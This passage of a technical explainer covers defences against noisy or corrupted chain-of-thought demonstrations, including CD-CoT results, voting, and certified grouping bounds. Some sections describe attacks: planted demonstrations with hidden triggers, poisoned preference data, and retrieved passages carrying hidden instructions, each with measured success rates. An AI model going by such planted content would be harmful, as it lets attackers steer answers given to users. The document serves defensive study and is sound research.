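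| Base 11, hard irrelevant | 17.0 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Symbolic, equal length, clean | 34.2 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 35.3 |
| Symbolic, equal length, hard irrelevant | 27.0 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| Symbolic, longer, clean | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

Lower temperatures were usually better for arithmetic, but greedy decoding did worst on the longer symbolic task. Zhou and colleagues found that very low temperatures tended to produce long, repetitive solutions, and up to 30% of the symbolic solutions ran past the length limit. Some scores at a temperature of 1 differ slightly from those in the main test.

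With clean base-9 demonstrations, voting over five answers sampled at a temperature of 1 did barely better than one greedy answer. Much of the apparent gain from voting came from undoing the randomness that the high temperature added. Even so, voting beat every single-answer setting in five of the nine rows, by up to 3.7 points.

The researchers did not report voting results at other temperatures, so the best temperature for CD-CoT is unknown from these results. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) drew 50 samples at 0.7 from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a recent small model. Compared with greedy decoding, voting raised accuracy from 63.3% to 77.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only from 87.5% to 89.4% on GSM8K. Choosing the best temperature for each task would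 have added at most 4.0 points for this model, but up to 16.9 for weaker ones.

An operator can compare a few temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 1, on questions with known answers. The test should measure the accuracy of the full vote, since the temperature that works best for a single answer may produce too little variety across several. Variety also depends on how much the model writes. When Wang and colleagues reduced the rationales to bare equations, voting raised LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.5 points. They suggest that shorter solutions give the model less opportunity to vary its reasoning.

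### Choosing the number of samples

Zhou and colleagues chose five samples for CD-CoT to match the number used in the self-consistency baseline, so five is not a proven optimum. Wang and colleagues used 40 in their main tests but recommend starting with 5 or 10, which usually gives most of the benefit. Bay and Yearick argue that the vote generally settles within a few dozen samples.

The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the two most probable answers. With two answers at 60% and 40%, about 65 independent samples are enough for the more probable one to win the vote 95% of the time. At 55% and 45%, this takes about 270 samples, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Even with enough samples to identify the more probable answer, that answer may be wrong.

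To choose how many solutions to sample, an operator can draw 40 for each test question, then repeatedly pick 5, 10 or 20 of them at random and count the votes. This requires no more model calls and shows where accuracy levels off. If the samples come from several contexts, each smaller group should include the same proportion from each context as the full set.

### Ties and unreadable answers

An odd number of samples rules out ties only when there are two possible answers. For example, five samples can give the answers 131, 131, 120, 120 and 121, which leaves 131 and 120 tied. CD-CoT has no stated rule for breaking ties, and many programs would return whichever tied answer they counted first. That arbitrarily favours the context whose samples come first.

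A random choice between the leaders is fairer, but with two possible answers it is right only half the time. Going from five samples to six then doesn't improve accuracy, which stays at 68% if p is 0.6. A better option is to draw more samples until one answer leads, up to a fixed limit. If the tie remains, the operator can return no answer or pass the question to a person.

A sample may also stop before it reaches an answer, or state one that the program cannot read. The program should not count "no answer" as a candidate, since three blank results would then beat two votes for 131. It can draw a replacement from the same context, which keeps each context's share of the samples the same. If many samples lack a readable answer, the operator should raise the length limit or change the requested format.

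The program also has to recognise different forms of the same answer. For arithmetic questions, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". That rule would misread "The answer is, in base 9, 131" as 9. A fixed last line containing only the answer and its base is safer. The base should be included because 109 in base 10 and 131 in base 9 are the same number but would count as different votes. In base 11, the program must keep the letter A, which stands for the digit ten.

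### Tasks without a short final answer

Essays and summaries have no short answers to count as votes. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could still work if there were a reliable way to tell whether two texts agree or contradict each other, but they did not test such a method.

If the useful part of the output is short, the operator can ask the model to give it separately and vote on that part. For example, a model that reviews a complaint could end with one of four categories, and the vote would ignore the explanation. For a form with several fields, the operator can vote on each field, but the winning values may come from different samples and conflict with one another. For computer code, the operator can run each sampled program on the same inputs and group the programs by their outputs.

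For free text, a model can compare every pair of answers, and the operator can return the answer that agrees with the most others. With five answers, this takes ten comparisons. The comparison needs a precise question, such as whether two summaries give the same cause for an accident, because vague answers can seem to agree with almost anything. It also needs testing on pairs that a person has already judged, because a model that misses contradictions will produce false majorities.

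## Limiting how many votes one bad demonstration can change

In CD-CoT, every context contains a rewrite of every noisy demonstration, so a flaw that survives in all the rewrites of one demonstration can affect every vote.

An operator can split the demonstrations into non-overlapping groups and build one context from each. The model answers the new question once per context, and the most frequent answer wins. A bad demonstration appears in only one context, so it can change only one vote. If the winner is far enough ahead, the operator can prove that a certain number of bad demonstrations could not have changed the result, whatever they contain. Researchers call a defence certified if it comes with such a proof.

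### How large the lead has to be

Suppose an operator splits 15 demonstrations of base-9 addition into five groups of three. For the question 62 + 58, the model answers 131 with four of the groups and 120 with the other, so 131 leads by three votes.

If one of the 15 demonstrations is corrupted, at worst its group switches its vote from 131 to 120. The lead then falls from three votes to one, because 131 loses a vote and 120 gains one, but 131 still wins 3–2. If two corrupted demonstrations are in different groups, both groups may switch, and 120 would then win 3–2.

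The same reasoning works for any number of groups. If t demonstrations are corrupted, they are in at most t groups and can change at most t votes. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead over any other answer by at most two. The winner therefore stands if

v₁ − v₂ > 2t

where v₁ is the winner's number of votes and v₂ is the runner-up's. The table applies this rule to five groups.

| Vote | Lead | Corrupted demonstrations the result is certain to survive |
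|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3–1–1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 0 |

These are worst cases. Two corrupted demonstrations in the same group can change at most one vote, and a group may still produce 131 despite a bad demonstration. A 4–1 vote may well survive two corrupted demonstrations, but the operator can't count on it.

The operator sees only the actual vote, which bad demonstrations may already have affected. The rule still applies, because replacing the bad demonstrations with sound ones would change at most t votes. After a 4–1 vote, the operator knows that correcting any one demonstration would not change the answer.

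A guaranteed answer is stable but may be incorrect. If the model adds in base 10 regardless of the demonstrations, all five groups may produce 120, and the rule then certifies that two corrupted demonstrations cannot change that answer.

### Conditions for the guarantee

Each group must have exactly one vote. If the operator draws five samples from each context and counts them all, one bad demonstration can change five votes. The operator can still use several samples by taking the most frequent answer within each context and counting it once.

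The randomness must also stay fixed. Otherwise a vote could change between runs even with the same demonstrations, and the operator couldn't compare the results with and without corruption. Greedy decoding and sampling with a fixed random seed for each group both meet this condition. Some hosted models return different outputs even at a temperature of zero, so the guarantee is only approximate for them.

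If the operator splits a list of demonstrations into groups of three, one extra demonstration at the top shifts the others and can change every group. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each item into a number. The number determines the item's group, regardless of what else is in the collection.

However, editing an item can change its number and move it to another group, altering both groups. Levine and Feizi therefore count an edit as two changes, a removal and an insertion. A 4–1 vote is certain to survive only one change, so one edit could overturn it. If the operator calculates a demonstration's number from its question alone, a demonstration with a corrupted rationale or answer stays in its original group. Retrieval causes a similar problem when the number of demonstrations is fixed. A planted demonstration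 joins one group and may push a good one out of another, so it can change two votes.

Finally, anything the groups share must be trustworthy, including CD-CoT's clean demonstration. Rewriting demonstrations one at a time doesn't break the guarantee, because each rewrite depends only on its own demonstration and the clean one. But selecting demonstrations by comparing their perplexity with their neighbours' can break it, because one corrupted demonstration may affect which others are kept.

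### What smaller groups cost

Splitting a fixed number of demonstrations into more groups leaves fewer in each context. The table shows three ways to split 15 demonstrations. The accuracy figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 different numbers of clean demonstrations and scored single answers, without grouping or voting.

| Split | Corrupted demonstrations a unanimous vote survives | Base-9 accuracy per context | Base-11 accuracy per context |
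|---|---|---|---|
| 15 groups of one | 7 | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| 5 groups of three | 2 | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| 3 groups of five | 1 | 50.5% | 32.1% |

Fifteen groups of one demonstration each could in theory withstand seven corrupted demonstrations, but only if all fifteen voted for the same answer, which is unlikely when each context is right a quarter of the time. Adding the trusted clean demonstration to every context helps without weakening the guarantee. Each context then contains two demonstrations, and GPT-3.5 scored 38.3% in base 9 with contexts of that size.

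A model that can learn a task from very few demonstrations can use more groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) makes a related argument about training, that voting over disjoint groups comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that it uses the learning method that needs the least data. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture.

Grouping doesn't have to take more samples than CD-CoT, since five groups produce five answers. But unlike CD-CoT, it suits prompts in which most demonstrations are sound. In NoRa's noisy prompts every demonstration contains noise, so every group would be affected and the guarantee would offer no protection. An operator could combine the two methods by first rewriting each demonstration to reduce the number of bad ones, then grouping the rewrites to limit the effect of those that remain. Zhou and colleagues did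 not test this combination.

### Deliberately corrupted demonstrations

Many accidental errors in demonstrations have little effect on the model's answer to a given question. An attacker who plants demonstrations, however, can choose the most damaging errors, make several of them favour the same wrong answer, and keep them plausible enough to pass a quick review. Some planted demonstrations affect the model only when a question contains a particular trigger, so a test on ordinary questions may not reveal them.

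Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, studied software that uses a few examples to infer a rule for transforming text, such as extracting the first name from a full name. On eight tasks selected for their fragility, one deliberately chosen change to an example always produced the wrong rule. Random typos did so 10.3% of the time, and random changes of a similar size did so 16.7% of the time. Testing with random noise can therefore make a system look much safer against an attacker than it is.

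Language models have the same kind of weakness. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests on models including GPT-4 in which attacks on demonstrations lowered accuracy by up to 10%. It also warns that traditional defences may miss these attacks because the attacks leave the model's weights unchanged.

The 2t rule covers both accidental and deliberate corruption because it holds whatever a bad demonstration contains. The operator still has to assume a value for t. For accidental noise, the operator can estimate it by checking a random sample by hand. If each of the 15 demonstrations has an independent 10% chance of being bad, there is a 59% chance that at most one group contains a bad one, which a 4–1 vote can withstand, and an 87% chance that at most two groups do, which a 5–0 vote can withstand.

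An attacker may supply many demonstrations and spread them across the groups, so the error rate in a past sample is a poor guide to how many will be bad. Putting all the demonstrations from one contributor or website in the same group limits that source to changing one vote, however many demonstrations it supplies, and t becomes the number of corrupted sources. This grouping also limits the effect of an honest contributor who makes the same mistake every time, but it doesn't help if one person can open many accounts.

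*ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to demonstrations with hidden triggers, using confidence and similarity scores to favour clean demonstrations. It beat existing defences by 26 percentage points on average. It can keep the demonstrations together in one context, but it doesn't provide the 2t guarantee.

### Evidence from training data

Levine and Feizi developed their method for poisoned training data. They split the training set into disjoint parts, trained a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. For at least half the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they guaranteed the vote's outcome against more than 500 inserted or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee covered only nine.

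*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later relaxed the strict separation by reusing each training sample in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. One bad sample can then change several votes, but the number is known from the pattern, and the provable guarantees can be stronger than with complete separation.

The approach also works on language models' training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack that manipulated 10% of the data used to train a model on human preferences. Against a single small model, OLMo-1B, at a temperature of 0.25, the attack succeeded in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on its target. When 20 models voted on each token, it succeeded in less than 2%. If the manipulated data was spread across the training set, it probably reached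 nearly all the groups, so the 2t rule could not have guaranteed this result. The paper calls its guarantees conservative, and here the defence did much better than the worst case.

### Evidence from retrieved passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, applied grouping to systems that retrieve passages and have a model answer from them. Their defence, RobustRAG, normally treats each of ten passages as its own group. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B answered 81% correctly without an attack. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer on 71%, even if an attacker wrote one of the passages. Most of the 10-point gap came from questions where the answer was right but its lead in votes was too small to guarantee it under attack.

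Their rule requires a lead of more than t rather than 2t because each planted passage can reduce the lead by only one vote. A planted passage pushes the last passage out of the ten, but they remove that passage's vote before measuring the lead, so the planted passage can only add a vote to the runner-up.

For short written answers, RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate responses and has the model compose an answer from the frequent ones. The guarantee was weaker for these answers. Mistral-7B scored 71% without an attack, but only 38% of its answers were certified as correct. When the researchers attacked the system by hiding instructions in a passage, it scored 72%, compared with 5% for an undefended system. The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system, rather than ten times as long, because each prompt contained only one passage.

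#### Putting the sound passages back together

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduces the drawbacks of splitting the material. The model first answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favoring higher-ranked documents to break ties. The model then gives its final answer using all of these documents together.

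The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, with ten documents. In the attacks, one document contained hidden instructions.

| Model and method | No attack | First document attacked | Last document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, undefended | 64% | 48% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RobustRAG | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% |
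| GPT-4o-mini, undefended | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The guarantee is less strict than the 2t rule. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. Under these conditions, the probability of removing every corrupt document approaches one as the number of documents grows. If the second model misses a contradiction, a corrupt document enters the final prompt and can affect the whole answer.

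For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random contexts, which can overlap, of two documents each from a ranking of 50, favouring documents near the top. The top document appears in about four of the 20 contexts on average, while the last one almost never appears. Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 72% to 54% when they attacked the top document, but did not change when they attacked the last one. An operator who reuses demonstrations across contexts should expect the same pattern and reuse only the most trustworthy ones.

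*PRA-RAG* (2026) compares combinations of passages by their meaning and chooses a result close to the majority of them. When a fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned, Vicuna-7B, an older model, had 68% accuracy on the MSMARCO question set using this method, and the attack succeeded in 1% of cases. RobustRAG did worse in the same comparison.

### Evidence from demonstrations

Researchers first used voting over disjoint groups of demonstrations to protect privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) wanted to use private records as demonstrations without revealing them. They split the records into groups, had the model answer once per group, and added random noise to the vote counts so that the result would reveal little about any single record. On film-review sentences, this method reached 95.8% accuracy, no lower than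 the versions without privacy protection. *SnapAudit* (2025), a study of how to audit such systems, describes the same procedure. An operator who only wants to limit the effect of bad demonstrations should leave out the noise, since it can overturn a narrow vote.

Grouping can also improve accuracy. *Submodular Context Partitioning and Compression for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports tests in which Mistral-7B classified texts using 40 demonstrations divided among several prompts. Choosing the groups with an algorithm gave better results than dividing the demonstrations uniformly or at random. But if the algorithm uses the whole pool to form the groups, a single corrupted demonstration may alter several of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

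Si and Zhang come closest to testing the guarantee on demonstrations. They divided the examples into disjoint groups, inferred a rule from each, and took a vote among the rules based on their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. They generated tasks with a narrow margin between the right rule and its rival, and voting recovered the right rule in every one they attacked. On Playgol, an existing set of text-transformation tasks, average accuracy under attack was 92.2%.

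On public tasks from the SyGuS benchmark, however, the winning rule usually led by only about one vote, even without an attack. An attacker who knew the groups could reduce accuracy to zero. Si and Zhang conclude that the defence helps only when the groups agree clearly, which they often don't in realistic tasks. They also found that language models were vulnerable to corrupted examples in 20 small tasks, but they mainly tested the defence with a conventional program.

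An operator can find out how often the groups agree clearly by running the vote on questions with known answers. Suppose the vote is right on 240 of 300 questions, and the lead is at least three votes on 150 of those. Accuracy is then 80%, but the operator can guarantee a correct answer against one corrupted demonstration on only 50% of the questions. The operator should also test the model on the same questions with all the demonstrations in a single context. If that scores 90%, using the vote to get the guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by 10 points. This may be worthwhile if outsiders can add demonstrations, but probably isn't if a trusted colleague wrote them all.

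## What the full procedure gained in tests, and what it cost

With noisy demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 20.8% of the NoRa questions correctly without a defence and 38.6% with CD-CoT. These are averages over the five tasks, both kinds of noise and all three noise levels. Zhou and colleagues report the gain as 17.8%, meaning percentage points, which is an 86% increase over the undefended score. CD-CoT took 20 model calls per question instead of one, and it needed a demonstration that a person had checked.

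### Comparison with other methods

The main tests used GPT-3.5 with the settings described earlier, including 300 questions per task. Zhou and colleagues compared CD-CoT with self-consistency, or voting alone, and with three methods that received extra information:

- Contrastive prompting received a clean demonstration, as CD-CoT did. The prompt presented it as a good example and the noisy demonstrations as bad ones, and the model answered the new question directly.
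- Backtracking received the position of the first noisy step in each demonstration. The model corrected the demonstrations with this hint before answering.
- Self-correction with the right answer let the model revise its answer to the new question up to twice, stopping as soon as the answer was correct.

The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks. The last method gives the model up to three attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires already having the answer to the question.

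| Method | Extra information | Clean demonstrations | Noisy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 31.6% | 20.8% |
| Voting alone | None | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| Backtracking | Position of the first noisy step | 31.6% | 17.7% |
| Contrastive prompting | One clean demonstration | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Self-correction with the right answer | Answer to the new question | 41.5% | 32.1% |
| CD-CoT | One clean demonstration | 39.1% | 38.6% |

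CD-CoT beat voting alone, backtracking and contrastive prompting in all 30 combinations of task, kind of noise and noise level. It beat self-correction with access to the right answer in 20 of them, but lost to it in all six family-relations settings, by 1 to 10 points.

When the demonstrations were clean, CD-CoT and voting alone had the same average accuracy, so the extra steps improved the average only under noise. CD-CoT was slightly behind on four tasks and 7.4 points ahead on the equal-length symbolic task. That lead may come from its additional clean demonstration, which gives CD-CoT a fourth example. Without any defence, going from three clean demonstrations to four raised accuracy on this task from 32.7% to 39.8%.

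The gains under noise also varied by task. The next table shows results averaged over the three noise levels, with those for irrelevant steps before the slash and those for inaccurate steps after it.

| Task | Voting alone | Contrastive prompting | CD-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 42.1 / 18.5 | 44.5 / 33.2 | 59.2 / 53.7 |
| Base 11 | 18.9 / 10.8 | 18.6 / 16.3 | 33.7 / 28.3 |
| Symbolic, equal length | 28.8 / 30.0 | 32.8 / 31.4 | 43.8 / 42.2 |
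| Symbolic, longer | 7.7 / 8.2 | 8.5 / 7.5 | 12.3 / 11.1 |
| Family relations | 45.3 / 42.5 | 44.4 / 41.1 | 51.8 / 50.1 |

The largest gain was in base 9 with inaccurate steps, where the model averaged 13.1% accuracy without the defense. On the longer symbolic task, CD-CoT nearly doubled accuracy, but GPT-3.5 still got almost nine in ten questions wrong.

CD-CoT lost little accuracy as noise increased. In base 9 with irrelevant steps, it fell from 59.7% at the easy level to 57.2% at the hard level, while voting alone fell from 51.1% to 36.2%. With inaccurate steps, CD-CoT scored 54.0%, 58.7% and 48.4% at the easy, medium and hard levels. The medium score is probably high by chance, since its standard deviation was 4.5 points.

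#### A score that can hide low accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much of the benefit of clean demonstrations a method keeps under noise:

share kept = (noisy score − score without demonstrations) / (clean score − score without demonstrations)

For CD-CoT in base 9 with hard inaccurate noise, this is (48.4 − 12.3) / (60.7 − 12.3), or about 75%. But each method is measured against its own clean score, so a method with low scores can still keep a high percentage. Self-Polish, which has the model refine the demonstrations unaided, kept 100% on the equal-length symbolic task with inaccurate steps because it scored 23.2% with or without noise. CD-CoT kept 98.5% on the same task but scored 42.2%.

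The same problem arises with other relative measures. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images. When the images were corrupted, models that first cropped the relevant region lost 26.3% of their accuracy on average, compared with 18.6% for models that answered directly. The cropping models were still more accurate in 79 of 96 comparisons. Accuracy under noise is therefore a better first measure for choosing between methods than the share of accuracy lost.

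### Which part earns the gain

CD-CoT adds a clean demonstration, a vote, and rewriting with a filter. No other method in the main test combined a clean demonstration with a vote, so that test can't show how much the rewriting contributes. Zhou and colleagues tested that combination separately, in base 9 only. They added the clean demonstration to the three noisy ones, then tested rewriting and voting on their own and together.

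| Noise in the three demonstrations | Clean demonstration added | Plus rewriting | Plus voting | Plus both (CD-CoT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, easy | 46.0 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 |
| Irrelevant, medium | 41.3 | 47.2 | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| Irrelevant, hard | 36.2 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
| Inaccurate, easy | 36.5 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
| Inaccurate, medium | 23.4 | 43.0 | 32.3 | 58.7 |
| Inaccurate, hard | 16.1 | 37.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 |

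The undefended model averaged 22.6% over these six settings. The clean demonstration raised this to 33.3%, adding a vote raised it to 43.4%, and adding rewriting raised it to 56.3%. About 21 of the 34 points gained came from the first two steps.

Compared with adding one clean demonstration and voting, rewriting added 2.7 points for easy irrelevant noise and 26.4 for medium inaccurate noise. The case for the full procedure is therefore much stronger when demonstrations contain false steps. An operator whose demonstrations contain only a few harmless asides may do nearly as well with one clean demonstration and a vote, which takes five calls per question and no rewriting.

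Correcting the demonstrations by hand worked even better. With four clean demonstrations and a vote, GPT-3.5 scored 67.3%, 7 to 20 points above CD-CoT's scores in the table. In the main test, CD-CoT scored only 60.7% in base 9 when all its demonstrations were clean from the start. Rewriting clean demonstrations seems to have made some of them worse, so an operator should not rewrite any that a person has already approved.

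The published tests always combine rewriting with the filter, so they don't show how much the filter contributes. It may contribute little on NoRa, because even an unchanged noisy demonstration would pass the filter.

#### Taking the clean demonstration out of the final prompt

The control covers only base 9, but the version of CD-CoT that omits the clean demonstration from the final contexts provides evidence for two more tasks. The table compares this version with voting alone and with the full procedure, at medium noise.

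| Task and noise | Voting alone | Rewriting and voting, clean demonstration left out | Full CD-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9, irrelevant | 39.0 | 56.7 | 60.7 |
| Base 9, inaccurate | 15.3 | 49.7 | 58.7 |
| Symbolic, equal length, irrelevant | 28.3 | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| Symbolic, equal length, inaccurate | 30.7 | 32.0 | 41.3 |
| Family relations, irrelevant | 45.0 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Family relations, inaccurate | 44.7 | 53.0 | 49.7 |

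In base 9, the repaired demonstrations account for most of the gain over voting alone. On the symbolic task, they added less than 5 points, while putting the clean demonstration back added more than 9. CD-CoT seems to have helped on that task mainly by supplying another good example, which an operator could do without rewriting any demonstrations.

On family relations, rewriting helped but the clean demonstration did not. As with masking, the benefit may have come from removing the reasoning rather than repairing it.

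#### Two different scores for the same test

On base 9, CD-CoT with its usual prompt scored 49% with medium irrelevant noise and 48% with medium inaccurate noise in the comparison of prompt wordings described earlier, but 60.7% and 58.7% in the main test. The paper doesn't explain this large discrepancy. Rewriting without a vote scored 47.2% and 43.0%, so the comparison of wordings may have left out the vote. This setting is worth checking first when trying to reproduce the results.

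### Results with other models

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with three other models at medium noise, using base 9, the equal-length symbolic task and family relations. The table shows each model's average result over the six combinations of task and kind of noise.

| Model | No defence | Voting alone | Contrastive prompting | CD-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.9% | 33.8% | 37.7% | 51.3% |
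| Gemini-Pro | 42.6% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 64.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19.8% | 22.9% | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama2-70B | 17.6% | 20.1% | 15.4% | 17.5% |

The two stronger models gained more than 20 points each. Gemini-Pro's accuracy in base 9 with inaccurate steps rose from 21.2% to 76.7%, not far below the 88.0% it reached with clean demonstrations and no defence. CD-CoT came first for Gemini-Pro in every setting except family relations with irrelevant steps, where it scored 57.7% and voting alone scored 60.0%.

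In one setting, base 9 with irrelevant steps, Mixtral did worse with CD-CoT than with no defence. Its accuracy fell from 16.3% to 8.7%, while contrastive prompting raised it to 24.4%. Both methods use a clean demonstration, but only CD-CoT rewrites the noisy ones, so the rewriting probably caused the loss. A model that is bad at base-9 addition can rewrite a correct rationale that contains a few stray facts into an incorrect one that still passes the filter.

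On the symbolic and family-relations tasks, CD-CoT was the best method for Mixtral, but it led the next-best method by only 1.0 to 3.3 points. The paper calls CD-CoT's advantage on most tasks significant, but with 300 questions per task, leads this small could be due to chance.

Llama2 gained nothing on average from CD-CoT. On family relations, CD-CoT slightly lowered its accuracy, from 41.9% to 39.3% with irrelevant steps and from 40.2% to 39.7% with inaccurate ones. Voting alone took less computation and raised accuracy to 46.7% and 46.0%, respectively.

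### Other noise and other tasks

Most of NoRa's irrelevant steps are far from the subject, such as chemistry facts in the middle of a sum. Noise that resembles a proper step might be harder to remove. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write irrelevant steps closer to the task, such as the remark that the place values in base 9 are units, nines and eighty-ones.

Under hard noise in base 9, CD-CoT scored 58.3% with the unrelated facts and about 60% with the closer ones. On the equal-length symbolic task, it scored 44% to 46% throughout. The closer facts also harmed the undefended model less. Some of this noise was inaccurate as well as distracting. One example equates 11 in base 9 with ninety-nine, when it is ten.

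The researchers also added noise to three tests outside NoRa, which were GSM8K, Blocksworld and Dyck languages. In Blocksworld the model must plan how to stack blocks, and in Dyck languages it must supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence.

| Test | Questions | No demonstrations | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, with CD-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 84.3% | 87.7% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
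| Blocksworld | 200 | 2.0% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Dyck languages | 250 | 12.4% | 40.8% | 29.2% | 35.2% |

CD-CoT recovered all of the loss on Blocksworld and about half of it on Dyck languages. On GSM8K the gain was five questions out of 300, which could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 did almost as well there without demonstrations. The paper gives no scores for voting alone on these tests, so part of each gain may come from the vote.

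### Model calls and tokens

With K noisy demonstrations, N rewrites of each and D samples, CD-CoT makes K × N + D model calls. In the main tests this was 3 × 5 + 5, or 20 calls, compared with five for voting alone. The rewriting calls can run in parallel, and so can the sampling calls, so the user waits for two rounds of calls rather than 20 calls in sequence.

If every question uses the same demonstrations, the 15 rewriting calls happen only once. For 300 questions, this reduces the total from 6,000 calls to 1,515.

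The next table shows the tokens used per question with medium irrelevant noise. Zhou and colleagues report CD-CoT's total and the tokens used for answering, and the difference is the number used for rewriting.

| Task | One undefended answer | Voting alone | CD-CoT, rewriting | CD-CoT, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 1,028 | 2,784 | 3,629 | 2,175 |
| Symbolic, equal length | 1,991 | 4,724 | 8,675 | 4,934 |
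| Family relations | 790 | 1,253 | 1,786 | 1,269 |

Rewriting accounts for about 60% of CD-CoT's tokens. If it generates new rewrites for every question, CD-CoT uses more than twice as many tokens as voting alone. Reusing the rewrites brings it to about the same number as voting alone in these three cases, though it uses 39% more on family relations with inaccurate noise. For 300 base-9 questions, reuse would lower the total from about 1.74 million tokens to 656,000.

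A program that retrieves different demonstrations for each question can rewrite each demonstration on first use and store the results. A pool of 1,000 demonstrations then takes at most 5,000 rewriting calls, however many questions follow. The operator has to discard a demonstration's stored rewrites whenever someone edits it, and all stored rewrites when someone replaces the clean demonstration.

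#### How the token count affects the choice of settings

In base 9 with irrelevant noise, the tokens used for answering fit a simple formula:

tokens ≈ 732 × contexts + 142 × samples

The formula implies that the researchers counted each context once, however many samples they drew from it. For two contexts and five samples, the formula gives 2,174 tokens, one fewer than the reported figure. Counted this way, five contexts take about twice as many tokens as two.

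Some providers may charge for the whole prompt again with every sample. They would then bill about 4,370 tokens for five samples regardless of how many different contexts the samples used, so an operator could give each sample its own context at no extra cost.

By the researchers' count, extra rewrites use relatively few tokens. With hard irrelevant noise in base 9, each additional round of three rewrites, one per demonstration, added about 412 tokens per question, so going from five rounds to ten would add about 2,060. Zhou and colleagues measured only token use when they varied the number of rounds, so their results don't show whether two or three rounds would have worked as well as five.

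They also didn't compare the methods using the same number of model calls. Voting alone with 20 samples would take as many calls as CD-CoT with new rewrites. The extra votes might narrow the gap for mild noise, where voting already helps, but would probably do little against hard inaccurate noise in base 9, where five votes barely helped.

### Whether the gains carry over to newer models

A short search found no replications of CD-CoT on models from 2025 and 2026. Later papers cite the method or use its test set for other purposes. Xu and colleagues mention it as earlier work on robustness but test corrupted images, and Sun and colleagues test FACT-E on NoRa but don't include CD-CoT.

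The older results suggest two opposite possibilities. One is that a newer model gains little from the procedure because noisy demonstrations do it little harm. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with damaged demonstrations, and in those cases a repair would have had no lost accuracy to recover.

But a more capable model can also gain more. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, inaccurate steps hurt Gemini-Pro the most, but it was also the best at repairing them. A current model could show the same pattern on a task it has to learn from the prompt.

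An operator can measure how much rewriting and filtering help a particular model by adding two runs to the comparison described earlier, with the same number of votes in every run. One uses the noisy demonstrations plus a clean one, and the other uses the full CD-CoT procedure. If the two scores are nearly the same, the operator can skip rewriting and filtering and keep the clean demonstration.

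## Why samples agree on a wrong answer

When most samples share an error, voting selects the wrong answer. The risk of such a wrong consensus, in which the most frequent answer is incorrect, depends on how many samples are wrong and how often the wrong ones give the same answer.

### Counting matching errors

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with the collision index. It is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random from those for one question, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then:

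collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The sum runs over all the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives eight answers to 62 + 58 in base 9, and three of them are the right answer, 131. The table shows three possible sets of values for the other five.

| The five wrong samples | Matching pairs | Collision index | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 121, 130, 141 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 131 wins 3–2 |
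| 120, 120, 120, 120, 121 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 120 wins 4–3 |
| 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 120 wins 5–3 |

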